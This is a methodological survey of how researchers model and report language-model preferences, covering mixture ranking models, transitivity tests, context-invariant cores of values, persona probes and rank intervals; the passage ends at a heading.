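Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's answers come from several consistent orderings, because its training text has millions of authors with incompatible values. They describe this as a way of modelling the choices and make no claim about mechanism. Their formula is

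P(x beats y) = Σ π(k) × [ α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) / (1 + e^(−(u(k,x) − u(k,y)))) ]

where the sum runs over the orderings, or components. The weight π(k) is the share of answers that come from component k, and u(k,x) is the score of x in that component. The random-choice term α(k) is the share of the component's answers that are a coin toss, since models sometimes decline to weigh two options and say that they are picking at random. If α is 0.2, even an enormous gap between scores gives a win rate of only 90 per cent.

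The researchers allowed up to five components and estimated their weights from the data. Under their prior, the first component takes a random share of the total weight, the second takes a random share of what is left, and so on, so later components stay small unless the data support larger weights. They then used the weights to calculate an effective number of components, e^(−Σ π(k) ln π(k)). This is 1 if one component has all the weight and 5 if five share it equally.

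People's answers to the Moral Machine are a useful check, because they really do come from many individuals. The fit found three components with weights of 59, 26 and 15 per cent, which makes an effective number of 2.57. The largest component protects children and pregnant women, and the second protects doctors and executives at their expense. The figures for the language models were:

| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
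|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |

The four numbers marked with an asterisk are unreliable because their fits converged poorly. Gemma 4 31B has a single ordering on the Moral Machine, which resembles the largest human component (rank correlation 0.68).

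Cities have only one correct order by population, so several components need not mean several sets of values. Denver is the 19th largest American city, but DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked it third in two components with a combined 41 per cent of the weight, and 41st in the largest component. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, and something similar could happen with a moral question that a model understands poorly.

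They tested the method by generating artificial choices from the formula and trying to recover the components. They report accurate recovery for up to four components, although the grid they describe covers one, two, three and five. With one component, the recovered scores matched the true ones almost perfectly. With five, the correlation was still 0.95 in their example, but the fit underestimated the share of random choices and gave imprecise estimates of the smaller components. Recovery also failed when random choices dominated or when many components had similar scores. DeepSeek's 4.89 falls in this less reliable range and is close to the limit of five, so it is better read as "many" than as an exact count.

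The mixture has about 250 parameters, compared with 49 in the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, so a closer fit would prove little. Chawla and colleagues therefore held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and tested the mixture's predictions on them. In most cases, it did at least as well as both versions of the single-ordering model, with and without the random-choice term. This is their best evidence, and it also weakens the explanation based on letters, because a random letter cannot help predict a pair left out of the fit.

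The gains were largest for half-lives and the Moral Machine and small or absent for jokes and cities. Chawla and colleagues explain the small gains by saying that the jokes and cities lists have nearly one component, but their table has values of up to 3.49 components for jokes and 4.86 for cities. For these lists, the extra components seem to add little to what a single ordering can predict.

### Other explanations for the components

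Nobody has observed a model switching between these orderings. If the answers are independent, repeating a question about a pair shows only the pair's win rate. A model that always has a 70 per cent chance of choosing x gives the same data as one that picks at random, for each answer, between a 90 per cent chance and a 50 per cent chance. The components are inferred from the pattern of win rates across 1,225 pairs, and other processes could produce a similar pattern.

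The simplest alternative explanation is that the components reflect differences between the prompts. The test for violations was run on each prompt separately, but the mixture was fitted to answers pooled over all four prompts and both orders. Half of the prompts assigned a role, such as professional comedian, so one component could reflect the comedian's preferences and another the default assistant's.

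The violations also don't increase with the number of components. Gemma 4 31B has one component on the Moral Machine and a median excess shortfall of 3.3 points, while GPT-OSS 20B has 3.86 components and a median excess shortfall of 2.6 points. Across the seven models, the rank correlation between the two measures on this list is −0.21. Something other than a mixture must cause at least some of the violations.

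Correlated noise is another possible explanation, and Chawla and colleagues concede that they cannot separate it from a mixture. For example, a model might always choose a trip to Paris with breakfast over the same trip without it, yet split evenly between either Paris trip and a trip to Rome. These win rates of 100, 50 and 50 per cent break strong stochastic transitivity. Correlated noise can produce them because whatever makes Paris more attractive in one answer raises the appeal of both Paris trips. With this kind of noise, the orderings vary continuously instead of falling into a few distinct groups.

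A model may also compare different pairs on different features. The psychologist Amos Tversky designed a series of gambles to provoke this in people, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Someone who ignores small differences in the odds picks the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but the better odds when comparing the first and last. These choices form a cycle, which can be explained without a mixture of orderings.

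Mixtures can't produce every cycle, which makes them testable. One ordering can agree with at most two of the three choices "x over y", "y over z" and "z over x", so in any mixture of orderings

P(x beats y) + P(y beats z) + P(z beats x) ≤ 2

The rates produced by the three orderings of the hospital, park and bridge add up to 2, which is the limit. Three rates of 80 per cent would add up to 2.4, so no mixture of orderings could explain them. The mixture Bradley-Terry model obeys the same limit. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, a study of people with brain injuries, used this inequality to distinguish choices that vary from choices that are inconsistent.

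Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, had ten Llama models choose between gambles. Only 11 of 600 tests showed substantial evidence against transitive choice, and a mixture of orderings usually described the choices best. But they had only 20 answers per pair of gambles. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (2026), the same team read exact token probabilities from 20 open models and found substantial violations in many of them.

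In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) present the most direct challenge to the mixture account. They asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which of two wrongs was worse, such as a breach of loyalty or an act of physical cruelty. Each model made 12 sets of choices, one for each combination of six severity levels and two option orders. In 36 of the 60 sets, the favoured option in each pair followed one ordering, but only 13 sets were compatible with any mixture of orderings.

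These figures do not show that one ordering explains the choices better than several. The first test checks only whether each rate is above or below 50 per cent, while the second constrains the rates themselves. A single ordering with equal independent noise is a special case of a mixture of orderings, so the 47 sets that fail the second test do not fit a single ordering with that kind of noise either.

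Option order probably explains part of the failure. Each set used one order, and swapping the options changed the ranking or the violations in 26 of 30 comparisons. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models fitted both a single ordering and a mixture. They call this an artefact and say that the averaged rankings match no individual set, although GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is identical to its ranking at the fourth level of severity. Averaging over the two orders is also the standard correction for a bias towards one position, so some of the structure in the averages may be real. Because they also averaged over severity, the two effects can't be separated.

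Their point about averaging still matters for Chawla and colleagues' pooled fit. An average of sets that each fit a mixture also fits a mixture, and an average of sets that do not may still fit one. So pooling prompts and orders can make data look more like a mixture, but never less.

The explanations make different predictions, which researchers could test on the same list of items:

| Explanation | Prediction |
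|---|---|
| Pooled prompts | A fit to one prompt, with fresh letters for every call, finds a single component |
| Unequal or correlated noise | A Thurstone model with separate variances and correlations predicts hidden pairs as well as the mixture does |
| Comparison on several features | Some triples exceed the limit of 2, even after averaging over option order |
| Several orderings | Complete rankings, each written in a single response, fall into a few distinct groups |

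The last test would come closest to observing the orderings, because all the choices in one response would come from the same draw. It needs many separate responses to one prompt. The model would also see its earlier choices as it ranked the remaining items, so those could influence the later ones and make the ranking look more consistent than separate answers would.

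## Is there a core of preferences that holds in every context?

A model with several preference orderings may still rank some pairs the same way in all of them, such as a cure for Alzheimer's disease above a nuclear war. The context-invariant core is the part of a model's preferences that stays the same across a stated set of contexts. Researchers have to state the set because no preference holds in every possible context, since a user can always tell the model to play a character who prefers the opposite.

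Under the strictest definition, the core contains only the pairs of outcomes that have the same winner in every context, so adding a context can shrink the core but not enlarge it. Under a looser definition, the core is a single set of scores that approximately describes the model's preferences in all the contexts.

### Four outcomes in three contexts

Suppose A, B and C are each one death averted in a different region, and D is a nuclear war. The scores are invented.

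| Outcome | Bare question | News article | Vlog | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.67 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| D | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3.00 |

The rankings correlate well enough to suggest a core with some variation around it. But D comes last by a wide margin in every context, and most of the agreement disappears without it:

| Measure | All four outcomes | Without D |
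|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, bare question and news article | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Rank correlation, bare question and vlog | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Rank correlation, news article and vlog | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| Pairs with the same winner in all contexts | 4 of 6 | 1 of 3 |
| Generalizability coefficient, one context | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| Variance explained by the first principal component | 92% | 50% |

The strict core contains A over C and each of the three regions over D (nuclear war). Without D, only A over C remains. Three random orderings would agree on any given pair a quarter of the time, so one agreement among three pairs is about what we would expect by chance. The model's dislike of nuclear war is a real preference that holds in all three contexts, but it isn't evidence of a stable ranking of the regions.

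A researcher can guard against this by repeating the calculation within groups of similar outcomes. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* found an average rank correlation between contexts of 0.96 over 50 outcomes. Within domains, the average was 0.88 for human lives, 0.92 for animals and 0.96 for world events. The five contexts in that study therefore share much more than the three in the example. Some of the agreement is trivial, however, because the money outcomes run from owing $100 million to receiving it, and any system that understands money will put them in nearly the same order. A core made of such pairs shows that the model understands the outcomes but gives little evidence about its values.

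### Averages and variance components

The simplest way to estimate a core is to average each outcome's scores over the contexts. This assumes that a one-point difference means the same in every context, which is doubtful because Thurstone and Bradley-Terry scores spread out when choices become more consistent. If the model were three times as decisive in the news article, its scores there would triple to 3, 6, 0 and −9. A and B would then tie on average, although two of the three contexts favour A. Standardising the scores in each context, as with the templates, removes this effect.

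An average can also be computed whether or not the contexts agree, so it needs to be reported with a measure of agreement. The variance components from the worked table of templates provide one when contexts replace templates. In the example, the outcome component is 4.11 and the interaction component is 0.56, which gives the coefficient of 0.88. Without D, the components are 0.17 and 0.83.

When a study compares several models, the core divides into a part that all of them share and a part specific to each model, which the model-by-outcome component estimates. Hung, using instruments as the contexts, found that this component made up 12.4 per cent of the differences between models. A model can therefore have a large core that is almost identical to every other model's.

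The same arithmetic covers several kinds of context at once. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) crossed patients with four features of the rating procedure, which makes 31 variance components. With outcomes in the patients' place, n(t) templates and n(c) contexts, the relative error in an outcome's average score is

σ²(OT)/n(t) + σ²(OC)/n(c) + σ²(OTC,e)/(n(t) × n(c))

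Extra templates leave the second term at its full size, just as extra runs do for a single template.

### A shared profile with a loading for each context

A factor model separates differences in decisiveness, which the variance decomposition counts as interaction, from real disagreement between contexts:

u(o,c) = a(c) + λ(c) × f(o) + r(o,c)

Here f(o) is outcome o's position in a shared profile, and the loading λ(c) is the strength of that profile in context c. The shift a(c) applies to all outcomes in the context, and r(o,c) is the remainder. A loading of 2 keeps the ordering but widens the gaps between outcomes, a loading near 0 gives the profile almost no influence, and a negative loading reverses it. A single factor could therefore explain nearly all the variance in the preferences of a helpful assistant and its exact opposite, even though the two share none, so researchers need to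 check the signs of the loadings before they call a factor a core.

Factor analysis does not give a unique solution. Doubling every f and halving every λ gives the same scores, as does reversing the signs of both, so analysts fix the scale and direction by convention. With two shared profiles, any rotation of the pair also fits equally well, so a factor that looks like "concern for human life" under one rotation may be a mixture of two factors under another.

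Testing a single-profile model also requires at least four contexts. If the scores are standardised, the model implies that the correlation between two contexts is the product of their loadings. With two contexts, there is one correlation, which is not enough to determine two loadings. With three, there are three correlations and three loadings, so the model can fit exactly even if it is wrong. With four, there are six correlations and only four loadings, so a wrong model can fail to fit.

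In the example, the ordinary (Pearson) correlations are 0.93, 0.93 and 0.79. If a single profile produced them, the squared loading of the bare question would be 0.93 × 0.93 / 0.79, or about 1.1, so the profile would explain about 110 per cent of the question's variance, which is impossible. Without D, the correlations are 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, and the same formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 / (−0.5) = −0.5, which is also impossible because no real number has a negative square.

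Principal component analysis gives no such warning, because there is always a profile that explains the most variance. The impossible loading therefore cannot be seen from the 92 per cent in the table. The 50 per cent without D is the lowest possible value for three outcomes, because three centred scores have at most two components.

Comparing loadings between prompts can mislead in much the same way as D does. For example, the loadings (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) and (0.9, 1.1, 1.0) have a correlation of 0.99 if it is calculated without subtracting each list's average, but −1 with the subtraction. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured how much training amplifies the effect of each persona attribute, such as gender or risk tolerance, on the answers of open models. Their multipliers from differently worded prompts correlated at 0.97 to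 0.99 before the shared average was removed and at 0.15 to 0.63 afterwards. Tucker's congruence coefficient, a standard way to compare loadings, also omits the subtraction, so *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of models as survey respondents, checks it against values from shuffled questions.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a pattern from one prompt could predict answers to new questions under another. When they reworded the prompt, newly fitted multipliers did better than rescaled old ones in all six pairs of model versions they tested. When they changed only the examples in the prompt, the old pattern often remained useful. A researcher could test for a core of preferences in the same way, by fitting a preference profile to all contexts but one and measuring how well it predicts choices in the one left out.

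### The published factor analyses

Very little work applies factor analysis to model values across prompts or personas, and it is unclear whether anyone has fitted a shared profile to utility scores from several deployment contexts. Four or five contexts and a few dozen outcomes would be enough for a first attempt, and Trhlik and colleagues have released such scores.

The large study closest to this question is *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026). It gave 45 human psychological questionnaires to 50 models and reduced each questionnaire to one score per model. A single component explained 47.1 per cent of the variance in these scores, compared with about 8 per cent expected from unrelated scores in a table that size. The component partly reflects how readily a model claims feelings and bodily sensations, and partly its tendency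 to give socially desirable answers. Ratings of the questions on these and four other properties explained only 22.1 per cent of the differences in how strongly questions relate to the component, so most of what it measures is still unexplained.

This component describes how models differ under one neutral prompt, not a profile that one model keeps across contexts. Plisiecki and colleagues also asked the models to answer as a typical human. The questions on which models then disagreed less tended to lose more of their link to their questionnaire's main factor, but the correlation was only −0.22, which is weak evidence that the factors themselves change with the framing.

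*Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) compared the correlations between values under two styles of prompt. Models showed the expected opposition between conservation and openness to change when given a full value prompt, but the pattern was less consistent when the prompt contained only the value's name. Prompt style can therefore change how a model's values relate to each other, as well as their levels.

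### Measurement invariance

Psychologists have a formal procedure for checking whether a test works the same way in different groups. For preferences, the groups would be contexts, the respondents would be many models or personas, and the questions would be outcomes that all reflect one trait, such as concern for animals. The score of outcome i for model m in context c is then

u(i,m,c) = τ(i,c) + λ(i,c) × t(m,c) + error

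where t is the model's level of the trait, λ is how strongly the outcome reflects the trait, and τ is the outcome's intercept, its score when the trait is at zero. Researchers test three increasingly strict conditions:

| Condition | What stays the same across contexts | What researchers may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which outcomes reflect which trait | Only the general structure |
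| Metric | Also the loadings λ | Relationships between traits |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts τ | Average levels of a trait |

Suppose we measure concern for animals by averaging a model's scores for three outcomes: saving 100 cats, 100 dogs or 100 elephants. If vlogs in the context raise the cat score by 1.5 in every model, the average rises by 0.5 even though no model cares more about animals. Scalar invariance fails, but the differences between models stay the same. If vlogs instead make the cat score depend twice as strongly on concern for animals, metric invariance fails and the differences between models are distorted too.

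Researchers test each set of equalities by adding it to the model and measuring how much the fit gets worse. *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025), a study of household energy and water use, accepts a condition if the fit indices change by at most 0.01. One of these is the comparative fit index, which equals 1 for a perfect fit. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) measured support for military AI in nine countries. Requiring equal loadings lowered the index by 0.002, and requiring equal intercepts lowered it by another 0.015, which is over the limit. Researchers therefore can't use its single scale to rank countries by average support. With two factors instead of one, the second drop was 0.009, just within the limit, so the result depended on how many factors the analyst chose.

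*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) found the same pattern in answers that a language model generated for simulated men and women. The index barely changed (0.954 to 0.953) when the loadings were held equal across the two groups, but dropped to 0.932 when the intercepts were held equal.

Most other tests involving language models compare them with people. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that without invariance between models and people, either the test is flawed or personality works differently in models, if they have it at all. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises a 2023 study by Dorner and colleagues in which three models took a standard personality inventory. The models agreed with both statements and their opposites, the questions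 did not form the five expected groups, and the human factor model fitted poorly even where the answers were internally consistent. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review, also concludes that human factor models in general fit language models poorly.

A model can be consistent with itself without resembling people, so these results do not rule out a core. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) proposes a more relevant check, invariance across languages, domains and deployment settings. This check is hard to apply to utility scores because it needs far more respondents than the five or so models in a typical preference study. The scores also have no natural zero, so if the reference outcome shifts between contexts, every intercept appears to shift with it.

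Some researchers consider strict invariance an unfair requirement. *GYROval* notes that the human index of emancipative values fails it across countries, except for the part about reproductive choice, and that Christian Welzel, who created the index, rejects the requirement. This is a reasonable argument against discarding every test that fails, but it doesn't justify comparing averages between contexts when the intercepts are known to change.

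### A probe that crosses personas

Scores and factors describe only a model's choices. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues looked for a common element inside the model (*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, 2026). They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose which of two tasks to complete, from a pool of 6,000 that included chat requests, maths problems and harmful requests. They fitted a utility score to each task, then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers at the end of the user's message, to predict the scores. The predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen on unseen tasks, and at 0.83 and 0.87 on topics missing from the training data.

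The team then gave Gemma six personas, among them a mathematician, a slacker and a sadist named Damien Kross, and measured each one's utilities separately. Their preferences were quite different, and no two sets of utilities, including the default assistant's, correlated above 0.51. The sadist's utilities correlated with the assistant's at −0.15. Yet when the probe trained on the assistant was applied to Gemma's internal numbers under the sadist persona, its predictions correlated with the sadist's utilities at +0.24. In all 42 combinations of training persona and test persona, the probe's predictions had a higher correlation with the test persona's utilities than the training persona's utilities did.

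Each probe's predictions also strongly reflected the preferences of the persona it was trained on. For pairs of personas other than the assistant, the predictions correlated at 0.67 with the training persona's utilities and only 0.43 with the target persona's. Training on four personas instead of one, with the same number of tasks, raised the average transfer from 0.49 to 0.71.

Gilg and colleagues tested whether the direction the probe found affects choices by adding it to Gemma's activations at the words describing one task and subtracting it at the words describing the other. Across the six personas, this steering raised the share of choices for the favoured task from about 5 to about 95 per cent. It could also make the sadist pick a helpful task, so the direction does more than strengthen obedience to the persona prompt. Removing the direction entirely, however, left 98 to 99 per cent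 of Gemma's choices unchanged, so the model doesn't need it to make a choice.

The results on Qwen are much weaker. The probe predicted utilities even better there, but steering moved choices by only 6 percentage points instead of 94, in a pilot with ten pairs of tasks. When the team retrained Qwen to be a sadist, transfer vanished, at −0.10 from assistant to sadist and +0.05 the other way. A probe on a small Llama model did transfer to characters that other researchers had trained into it, so retraining does not always have this effect. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a smaller model may use shared representations for its personas' preferences, while a larger one keeps them separate. They have narrowed their claims accordingly. In the conference abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* they called the representation "largely shared across personas", and in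 the current version they say that some preference information transfers.

### Why a shared representation is not a shared set of values

Gemma's personas seem to share an internal direction that represents what the current persona favours, although they favour different things. The probe scored harmless responses above harmful ones under the default assistant, but scored the harmful ones higher under the sadist persona. Open-ended steering gave a similar result, since pushing along the direction made the sadist's replies more evil but did not make the assistant's replies evil.

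In the factor model, a core exists only if f(o) is the same in every context. Gilg and colleagues' probe shows that Gemma represents f in roughly the same place under each persona, whatever values f takes. This doesn't establish a core, because a model could have no preferences in common across contexts and still represent them in the same place. The reverse is also possible.

The team also ran a principal component analysis on the utilities of 16 personas over 500 tasks, and two components explained 52 per cent of the variance. Their plot shows the personas as the data points. In that case, the usual method would first subtract each task's average over the personas, and a core of preferences would consist of exactly those averages. The 52 per cent would then describe only how the personas differ, not what they have in common.

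### Noise, separate stances or a trained character

Researchers who believe in a real core treat the variation between contexts as noise around it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* offers some support, since a single ranking predicted at least 89 per cent of hidden choices for every model and domain it tested. But those choices all came from one kind of prompt, so they show consistency within a context. Trhlik and colleagues found more preference shifts between contexts than from changing the temperature or lightly rewording the prompt, so noise alone can't explain the variation.

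Trhlik and colleagues instead describe a model's preferences as a "context-indexed family of stances". *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) similarly finds that models' preferences between news sources depend on the use, such as recommending readings for a seminar. But a person with settled values would also recommend different sources for different purposes. A model could likewise follow one fixed rule for adapting to context. Researchers can test this by fitting the rule in some contexts and checking whether it predicts the model's choices in a new one.

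The remaining possibility is that training gives a model a default character whose preferences hold as long as that character is active. Adding "You are a helpful assistant" to the prompt left Gemma's utilities almost unchanged (correlation 0.975), while the sadist persona reversed many of them. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the default character to a direction in the models' activations. The paper calls a model's position along it "somewhat fragile", because deliberate prompting and some ordinary conversations can push the model away from the assistant. Gilg and colleagues also looked for traces of the assistant underneath the other personas and found that it ranked behind the mathematician, so the default character does not seem to be a hidden agent behind them.

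The default character is the explanation that best fits the evidence so far, because it accounts for why ordinary tasks move preferences a little and a hostile persona moves them a lot. It does not explain why a vlog script should change the ranking of similar outcomes, unless writing as a vlogger moves the model partway to another character. Researchers could test this explanation by measuring each context's position on the assistant axis and its loading on the shared profile. If the trained character is the source of the core, the loadings should fall steadily as the model moves away from the assistant.

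### When the average describes no context

A summary of core preferences may not match what the model does in any context. Suppose options A, B and C score 3, 0 and 2 in a news article and 0, 3 and 2 in a vlog. Their averages are 1.5, 1.5 and 2, so C ranks first, although the model would choose A when writing news and B when writing vlogs. Wasson and colleagues raised this problem with their own averaged rankings of moral wrongs.

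The objection defeats the claim that the model "really" prefers C. It matters less to someone who must choose one outcome for all contexts, such as a developer setting a default, because C is a sensible compromise. The contexts' scores also correlate at −0.93 in this example, and a negative correlation is a clear sign that the average isn't estimating anything the contexts share. Cases like the four outcomes above are harder, because the average ordering (A, B, C, D) matches the ordering from the bare question and D keeps all the correlations positive, yet B still ranks below C in the vlog context.

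## How should preferences and rankings be reported?

A ranking gives every item an exact place, even when there is little evidence for it. A reader who sees only an average ordering of A, B, C, D can't tell that C beats B in vlogs, or whether B and C were too close to separate.

Preference studies produce two kinds of ranking. One ranks many outcomes by a single model's choices. The other ranks several models on one value, such as how readily each chooses its own interests over a small favour to a user. A ranking of outcomes may have hundreds of items, and their scores come from one fit, so an error in one score affects the others. A ranking of models is short, and the models usually answer the same questions, so researchers can compare them question by question. They should compare choice rates rather than utility scores, because a more decisive model spreads its scores further apart.

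### Rank intervals

A rank interval is the range of ranks that the data leave open for an item. Calculating one takes a significance test between that item and each of the others. With M items, and 1 as the best rank,

best possible rank = 1 + number of items significantly better

worst possible rank = M − number of items significantly worse

Suppose X is one of five outcomes in a list. One of the others is significantly better than X, two are significantly worse, and the test against the fourth is inconclusive. The best possible rank for X is 1 + 1 = 2 and the worst is 5 − 2 = 3, so its rank interval is 2 to 3.

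*Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) measured how often each of four values won when models faced everyday dilemmas from Reddit advice forums. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, exploration and growth did not differ significantly from achievement and impact (p = 0.652). Both won significantly more often than security and stability, and all three beat benevolence and connection. The top two values should therefore each be reported with a rank interval of 1 to 2, security and stability with rank 3, and benevolence and connection with rank 4.

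A test at the 5 per cent level has a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference between two equal outcomes. In a list of 50, each outcome is compared with 49 others. If all 50 were equal and the tests were independent, each outcome would have a 92 per cent chance of at least one false difference, and every false difference wrongly removes a rank from the outcome's interval.

Holm's correction makes the tests stricter. The researcher sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with α/K, the next with α/(K − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. For a rank interval, the researcher does this twice with α = 0.025, once for items that may be better and once for items that may be worse. Suppose the tests of whether A and B are better than X give p-values of 0.001 and 0.02. Without a correction, both pass, and X's rank interval contains only 3.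 With Holm's correction for four tests, the first two thresholds are 0.00625 and 0.0083, so only A passes and the interval is 2 to 3.

The correction could also matter for GPT-4o in *Growth First, Care Second?*, where growth beat security with a two-sided p-value of 0.018. If it is uncorrected, that p-value is just above 0.0167, the first threshold for three comparisons, and the interval for security would be 1 to 3 instead of 2 to 3.

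Each of these intervals has a 95 per cent chance of containing its item's true rank. That is enough for a claim about one outcome chosen in advance, such as shutdown. A researcher who looks at the ranking and then writes about the top five needs all the intervals to be right at once, so the correction must cover every test in the study. With 50 outcomes, this raises the lead needed to pass the first threshold from 3.3 standard errors to about 4.1.

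### Error bars and bootstrap ranks

Many papers plot each score with its own 95 per cent error bar and treat two items as different only if the bars don't overlap. This test is too strict for a single pair. If two independent scores each have a standard error of 1, the bars overlap until the gap reaches 3.9, but a gap of 2.8 is already significant. The test can still be too lenient for a long list, because a gap of 3.9 is only 2.8 standard errors of the difference, and a list of 50 requires 3.3 at the first step.

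Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) explain in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* that ranks depend only on differences between scores, so researchers need intervals for those differences. Error bars on single utility scores also change with the choice of zero. If one outcome is fixed at zero, it has no error bar, and its noise becomes part of the error bars on all the others.

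Another common method is the bootstrap rank range, the middle 95 per cent of an item's ranks across resamples of the answers. This range can be too narrow when items are tied. Suppose ten items are equally preferred and one comes out on top by luck. Every resample comes from the same data, so the lucky item usually stays near the top, and its range may run from 1 to 5 even though all ten ranks are equally correct.

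Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, tested ranking methods on artificial data with known true ranks, using coverage targets of 90 to 98 per cent. Bootstrap ranges contained the true rank 98.4 per cent of the time without ties but only 66.1 per cent with them. Holm-corrected intervals contained it 99.9 and 98.4 per cent of the time, respectively. The test is demanding because an interval for a tied item has to include every rank that the tied items share. The corrected intervals are also wider than necessary, because their coverage exceeds the target. But lists of similar outcomes, such as lives in different regions, may well contain near-ties, so the safer method is worth the extra width.

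### What rank intervals look like on real data

The three 2026 papers on rank intervals discussed here all rank models by the quality of their answers, using people's votes or exam accuracy, so applying their method to preferences is an extension. The arithmetic carries over, since it uses only differences and their standard errors. But the method requires a single score per item, which a model with several orderings doesn't have.

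Neuhof and Benjamini calculated rank intervals for 45 models from Arena, a platform where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The top model's interval contained only first place. The next seven models all had intervals within 2 to 8, and GPT-4.1, in 12th place, had an interval of 9 to 20. Arena publishes its own "rank spread" for each model. The corrected intervals matched it for 23 of the 45 models and were wider for nearly all the rest.

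Avelar Menendez and colleagues let each model's score change with the type of prompt, which is close to what a study of deployment contexts needs. They used about 140,000 votes on ten models. Grok-4 was clearly first on prompts that asked for something specific, with a rank interval of 1, but its interval for problem solving was 6 to 10. On maths, Qwen-Max came first with an interval of 1 to 7, and six of the ten models could have been first.

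In an older set of about 55,000 votes on five models, the rank intervals widened as prompts got longer. Beyond 1,127 tokens, every model's interval ran from 1 to 5. These data therefore can't order the five models on long prompts, but that doesn't show the models are equally good. The result also depends on the assumption that scores change linearly with prompt length. In a preference study, readers could just as easily mistake a wide interval for indifference.

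Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, show that the interval depends on what the researcher counts as one observation. They used 15 models' answers to the MMLU exam, with 57 subjects and 100 wordings of the prompt. The ranks were clearly separated when each answer counted as one observation, and about as clearly separated when each wording did. When each subject counted as one observation, the intervals overlapped, so that three models could hold fourth place. The rankings therefore depended more on the subject than on the wording.

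All three analyses use the same average differences between models and change only the estimate of noise. In a preference study, the observations could be answers, templates or contexts, but only intervals computed over templates or contexts are informative about new prompts.

With enough calls, even a preference of 51 to 49 becomes statistically significant. Neuhof and Benjamini therefore suggest that researchers set an indifference margin in advance, within which a gap is too small to matter. With a margin of two percentage points, their intervals on MMLU overlapped whichever observations they used. A preference study might treat any choice rate between 45 and 55 per cent as a tie.

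Researchers may also want to predict where an outcome would rank in an untested context. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* builds a prediction interval from the intervals in the tested contexts, leaving out the extremes when there are enough contexts. With five contexts and 95 per cent intervals, its formula can guarantee a correct prediction only 62 per cent of the time, and a 90 per cent guarantee takes 39 contexts. The paper's plots use a setting that guarantees 45 per cent. The method also assumes that contexts are drawn at random, whereas researchers usually choose contexts such as a news article or a vlog on purpose.

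### Reporting the whole distribution

Ranks don't show how large the differences between items are, so Neuhof and Benjamini advise publishing scores alongside the ranks. For a choice between two outcomes, the most useful figures are the choice rate in each context and how much that rate varies across prompt templates.

Reports should also include answers that aren't choices, and a single "refused" category is too coarse for them. In Hung's study, besides refusing, Claude gave malformed answers 14.7 per cent of the time, deflected 2.4 per cent and hedged 1.2 per cent. Hung counted cut-off responses separately because some still contained a usable answer. A study that allows "equal" or "depends" should also report a count for each.

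To summarise how far a context moves the whole pattern of answers, researchers can use a distance between two sets of probabilities. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each set with the average of the two. For sets p and q with average m = (p + q) / 2,

JS = ½ Σ p × ln(p / m) + ½ Σ q × ln(q / m)

The imagined model picked x 80 per cent of the time for the bare question and 30 per cent while writing an article. The averages are 0.55 and 0.45, and the JS divergence is 0.13 with natural logarithms. With logarithms to base 2 it is 0.19, and the square root of that, the Jensen-Shannon distance, is 0.44. A report therefore has to state which version it uses. Huang and colleagues use the divergence with natural logarithms.

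Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, measured the distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between GPT-4.1's simulated answers and those of 2,073 people in 78 choices between designs, such as app layouts. The average distance was 0.17 (about 0.02 on Huang's scale) when one prompt described the whole group of people, and 0.45 when each prompt described one person.

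Reporting only the distance would have left out much of what went wrong. Even with the group prompts, the model's most popular option matched people's in only 53 per cent of the choices. Kuric and colleagues also reported entropy, scaled so that 0 means everyone picks the same option and 1 means an even split. It was 0.86 for people, 0.93 for the group prompts and 0.28 for the individual ones. The simulated answers were therefore spread slightly too evenly with the group prompts and varied far too little with the individual ones.

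Noise also creates distance, as it did between repeats in the study by Huang and colleagues. Researchers should therefore report the distance between repeats of the same prompt next to any distance between contexts.

### One finding, reported two ways

The country rankings in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* can be boiled down to a headline:

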